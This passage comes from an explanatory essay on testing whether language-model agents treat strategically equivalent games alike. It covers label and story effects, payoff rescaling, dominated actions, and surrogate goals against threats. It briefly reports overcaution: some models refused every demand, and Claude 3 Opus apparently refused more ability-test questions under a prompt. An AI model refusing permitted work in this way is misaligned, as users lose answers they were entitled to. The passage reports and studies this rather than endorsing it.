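(1 − *e*)*g* > *eL*, or equivalently *e* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

For Alice's friend, switching from Chicken to the bonus game gains 1 if the correspondence holds. In the worst failure, both players insist in the bonus game and Alice gets 1 when she would have won 9 in Chicken, a loss of 8. Switching is therefore worthwhile if violations occur in fewer than one case in nine, and 26 trials without a violation are enough to show that the rate is this low. At a violation rate of 1%, switching is worthwhile unless the loss is at least 99 times the gain.

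If the principal tests each agent separately, it has to add up their violation rates, because two agents that each deviate 1% of the time can affect up to 2% of outcomes. Repeating one pair of games 300 times shows only how the agents play that pair. To learn about a whole class of games, the principal should draw pairs at random from that class. It should also test again when a developer updates the model.

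Agents that randomise need a different test, because an agent that insists half the time will often make different choices even when it plays the same game twice. The principal can instead compare how often the agent insists in each game, but this takes more data. With 300 plays of each game, the estimated difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 19,000 plays of each game.

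### What people do when the name changes

In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American students and Israeli pilots played a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. The researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. People who knew the players used their reputations to predict their moves. They greatly underestimated how much the name would affect cooperation, both in the first round and overall, and they could not tell who would cooperate and who would defect. A principal would therefore have learned more from a trial than from asking these people.

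The two versions had identical payoffs, so this violates Assumption 2 unless the name counts as part of the game, like the signs at the two bridges.

Changing the size of the payoffs seems to matter less to people. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which larger stakes usually had modest effects, which depended on the task and on the size of the stakes relative to income. These effects don't necessarily violate Assumption 2, because if someone values her second thousand dollars less than her first, multiplying every sum of money by a thousand gives her a game that isn't isomorphic to the original.

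Evidence on Assumption 1 has the same problem. People cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, even though defecting earns them more money. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) reports an experiment designed to test two explanations, altruism and the wish to build a reputation. Altruism changes the payoffs, and reputation requires repeated play. Either can make cooperating worthwhile, in which case the principal's mistake was to write down the wrong game.

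### Letters, order and stories

Language models can react to details that few people would notice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes repeated matrix games in which the researchers swapped the action labels A and B or replaced them with Z and Y. It reports that the models favoured particular letters, although their beliefs about their opponents hardly changed. Stating the model's beliefs in the prompt removed much of this bias.

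The order in which options are listed matters as well. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), randomly changing it lowered models' scores by 10.5 percentage points on average, apparently because they had partly relied on an option's position to coordinate. Being first on the list can serve as a focal point. Experiments that never vary the order can't detect this. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, the options in the main experiment were always A and B, in that order.

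These biases violate Assumption 2, but a principal can often work around them. The principal needs the agents to play two games the same way, and they may still do so if each agent has the same bias in both. The bonus game can keep Chicken's labels, order and story, so that only the payoffs differ. This doesn't help when the new game has different actions, as in the Demand Game, where the commissions have to give up their armies.

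Stories can have larger effects. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Gharagozlou (2026) reanalysed experiments in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 played four social dilemmas, with 300 runs for each combination of model, game and story. The models cooperated 31 percentage points more often in a story about friends sharing than in one about business, so at least 31% of choices must have differed between the stories. At that violation rate, switching games is worthwhile only if the possible loss is less than about 2.3 times the gain.

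Those models are several generations old, but *GT-HarmBench* finds a related effect in newer ones. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story made 14 models 7.7 percentage points more likely to choose an equilibrium action in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. When the researchers removed the stories from 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the vast majority of models defected. According to the models' reasoning, the stories had led them to consider consequences outside the game, so the listed payoffs may have been incomplete, as they can be for altruistic people.

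A principal therefore can't rely on tests with bare payoff tables if its agents will read emails and contracts. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) offers a simple template for a better test, which keeps the agent's instructions and the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma fixed and describes the choice in standard, moral or risk terms.

### Larger and smaller payoffs

Han and colleagues tested the rescaling part of Assumption 2. Five language models each played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers multiplied all four numbers by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and collected 200,000 decisions in five languages.

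Multiplying every penalty by the same factor gives an isomorphic game, even when the game is played for ten rounds, so the models should have cooperated equally often at every scale.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
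| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

To check whether chance could explain the variation, Han and colleagues randomly reassigned the scales to the games 2,000 times for each model. The reassignments almost never produced ranges as large as the real ones.

The models changed in different directions. The average across all five varied by only 15 points, while three of the models each varied by more than that. A principal should therefore test each model separately. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt, though the translations weren't exact equivalents. For example, the Chinese and Arabic versions listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward.

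The largest changes occurred at small scales, where every penalty was a fraction or at most 1. Changes between ordinary and very large numbers followed no consistent pattern. At the two smallest scales, all five models also cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, and two did this at every scale. The models may have misread the game at these scales, or reacted to the decimal points rather than the size of the payoffs. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A principal can avoid part of the problem by choosing units in which both games have whole-number payoffs of similar size.

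Training can make models less sensitive to such changes. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The model solved familiar textbook games perfectly. But even counting the best of four attempts, it found an approximate equilibrium in only 34% of random, unnamed games with two actions per player and 18% of those with three. After the researchers trained the model on solved examples, reordering the actions or rescaling the payoffs changed its answers only slightly.

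### Extra actions and missed equilibria

In the same study, Nie and colleagues tested Assumption 1 directly. They took games with three actions per player and gave each player nine more, all of which iterated elimination would remove. The trained model solved 95% of these larger games, compared with 97% of the original ones. It failed when the added actions were random, and it solved only 7% of genuine games with twelve actions per player. So it must have ignored most of the dominated actions. But the researchers asked it to calculate an equilibrium for both players, and a model that can do this may still choose differently when it plays.

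An added option can also influence a choice without being chosen. Marketers use such decoys, for example by placing an inferior product next to the one they want to sell. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tests a model that sorts customers' banking questions into categories. When the researchers added an irrelevant or merely similar category, the model's top choice changed for 5–6% of questions, and for 14–16% of those where the choice was close. Part of this change is noise, because the model's probabilities also vary when it answers the same question twice.

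Adding a near-copy of an existing category changed the top choice for 15% of questions, and for 31% of the close ones. In some of these cases the model may have picked the copy, which would be harmless for a principal that treats duplicate actions as one. Sorting questions is not a game, but if a dominated action had the same effect in Chicken, a violation rate of 5–6% would still allow losses of about 16 times the gain.

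Models sometimes play dominated actions too. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". They also found that GPT-4o sometimes failed to hand over its move to a mediator, although it understood that doing so was best.

Repeated elimination is riskier than a single round. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026), four open-weight models played all 144 games from Frey and Atkisson's simulation. Each game appeared in four forms so that biases towards particular labels or positions would cancel out. The models played closest to equilibrium when both players had a dominant action. Like people, they did worse as the games required more steps of reasoning.

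The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers could detect which action the payoffs favoured for the model itself, but not which they favoured for its opponent. This may help explain the decline, since an agent has to consider its opponent's incentives to get past the first round of elimination.

Assumption 3, that agents play a pure equilibrium if there is one, often failed. In the 18 games with two pure equilibria, pairs of agents coordinated 17–33% of the time with three of the models and 44–56% with GPT-OSS, the only reasoning model. People coordinated 47–53% of the time. Two players who tossed coins would coordinate half the time. A principal that relied on this assumption to rank Chicken against a sure 5 would therefore be wrong at least about as often as it was right.

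### Making a model adopt a surrogate goal

A principal who gives an agent a surrogate goal creates a correspondence instead of assuming one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal, using a threat to burn money as the harmless threat.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, comparable to spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model being tested has to recommend giving in or refusing.

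Some models initially refused every demand, so they would have treated threats to burn money and threats to spread rumours alike even without a surrogate goal. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, which made their behaviour more varied.

They compared four methods:

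1. **A simple prompt.** It explains surrogate goals, asks the model to adopt one and gives examples of the different kinds of threat.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the most successful version, they recorded how the model responded to each ordinary threat and trained it to give the same responses to the surrogate threat.
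3. **Three steps.** A program first asks the model whether the text contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the program asks the model in a new conversation to rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat. In a third conversation, the model responds to the rewritten text.
4. **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers estimated how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. They then averaged the squared differences between the two rates over all scenarios. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

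With only 20 responses per version, chance alone can make a perfect method look bad. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the squared difference between the rates in two samples of 20 averages 0.025, as if the rates were 16 percentage points apart. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of this noise, so some of their results are slightly negative.

They also checked for side effects, using the ordinary threats, the pointless threats, standard ability tests and 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. For example, a model with a surrogate goal shouldn't campaign against an artist who burns banknotes.

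| Method | Same response to both kinds of threat | Average change when money might burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt, with written reasoning** | Much worse than the other methods | Slightly over 5 points |
| **Simple prompt, answer only** | Much worse than the other methods | Over 10 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1–5 points |

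Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the simple prompt did not. It also lowered some models' scores on the ability tests, notably those of Claude 3 Opus, which seems to have refused more questions. Training the translator made little difference. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it matched responses well and had the fewest side effects.

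The three-step method probably does better than the simple prompt because of what the model is given when it responds. The simple prompt leaves it clear that burning money won't hurt the user, which gives the model a reason to refuse. It also explains surrogate goals, which may lead the model to answer like a game theory text. In the three-step method, the model is given only an ordinary threat when it responds, so if the first two steps work, it must respond as it would to any ordinary threat. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original text, so side effects are rare. Fine-tuning instead teaches the model the desired response without mentioning surrogate goals.

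How accurate the match must be depends on the threatener's payoffs. In the earlier extortion example, Bob gains 4 if Alice's representative pays and loses 1 if it refuses, so a threat that works with probability *p* is worth 5*p* − 1 to him. If the representative gives in 5 percentage points less often when he threatens to burn money than when he threatens to use advertisements, the threat to burn money is worth 0.25 less to him. He will then go back to advertisements unless their legal risk lowers his payoff by more than 0.25.

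The experiments have several limits. The models are old, and GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned in April 2024, refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The model could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might call the police or run advertisements of its own, and it isn't always clear what the equivalent response to a harmless threat would be. No one played the threatener. A model that treats both kinds of threat alike protects its user only if threateners believe that it treats them alike. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

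### Trying out different institutions

A principal can also compare the games' results directly, without relying on the assumptions. *CoopEval*, described earlier, compares mediators, contracts, repeated play and reputation this way, using four social dilemmas and six models.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these institutions can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if another round is likely enough (for reputation, this requires the more detailed record of past play). But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each. A principal that assumed either the best or the worst equilibrium would therefore have ranked the institutions equally. In the trials, however, contracts closed far more of the gap between universal defection and full cooperation than reputation did.

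The ranking also depends on which models take part. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who start out evenly split between the models and gradually switch to whichever earns more.

| Institution | Gap closed with equal shares | After users have switched |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

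Switching between models drives out the few cooperative agents when there is no institution, but when there is one, it drives out the agents that use it badly. A platform whose users can easily change models might therefore choose repeated play, which works almost as well as contracts in the long run and needs no one to enforce payments. If the mix of models is fixed, contracts look better. Mediators came second when each model had an equal share of the mix, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, the weakest models, often failed to hand over their moves to the mediator.

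The models also had to design the mediators and contracts themselves, with mixed success. In the trust game, most models' contracts made cooperation an equilibrium only 50–67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the agents voted on the proposals, the group often needed only one good contract.

Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairs. The prompts also told every model to maximise its own points, whereas a company's agents may have other instructions. Even so, the trials revealed behaviour that a principal would not have predicted from theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lowering the chance of another round made the reputation systems more effective, although it should have weakened the incentive to protect one's reputation.
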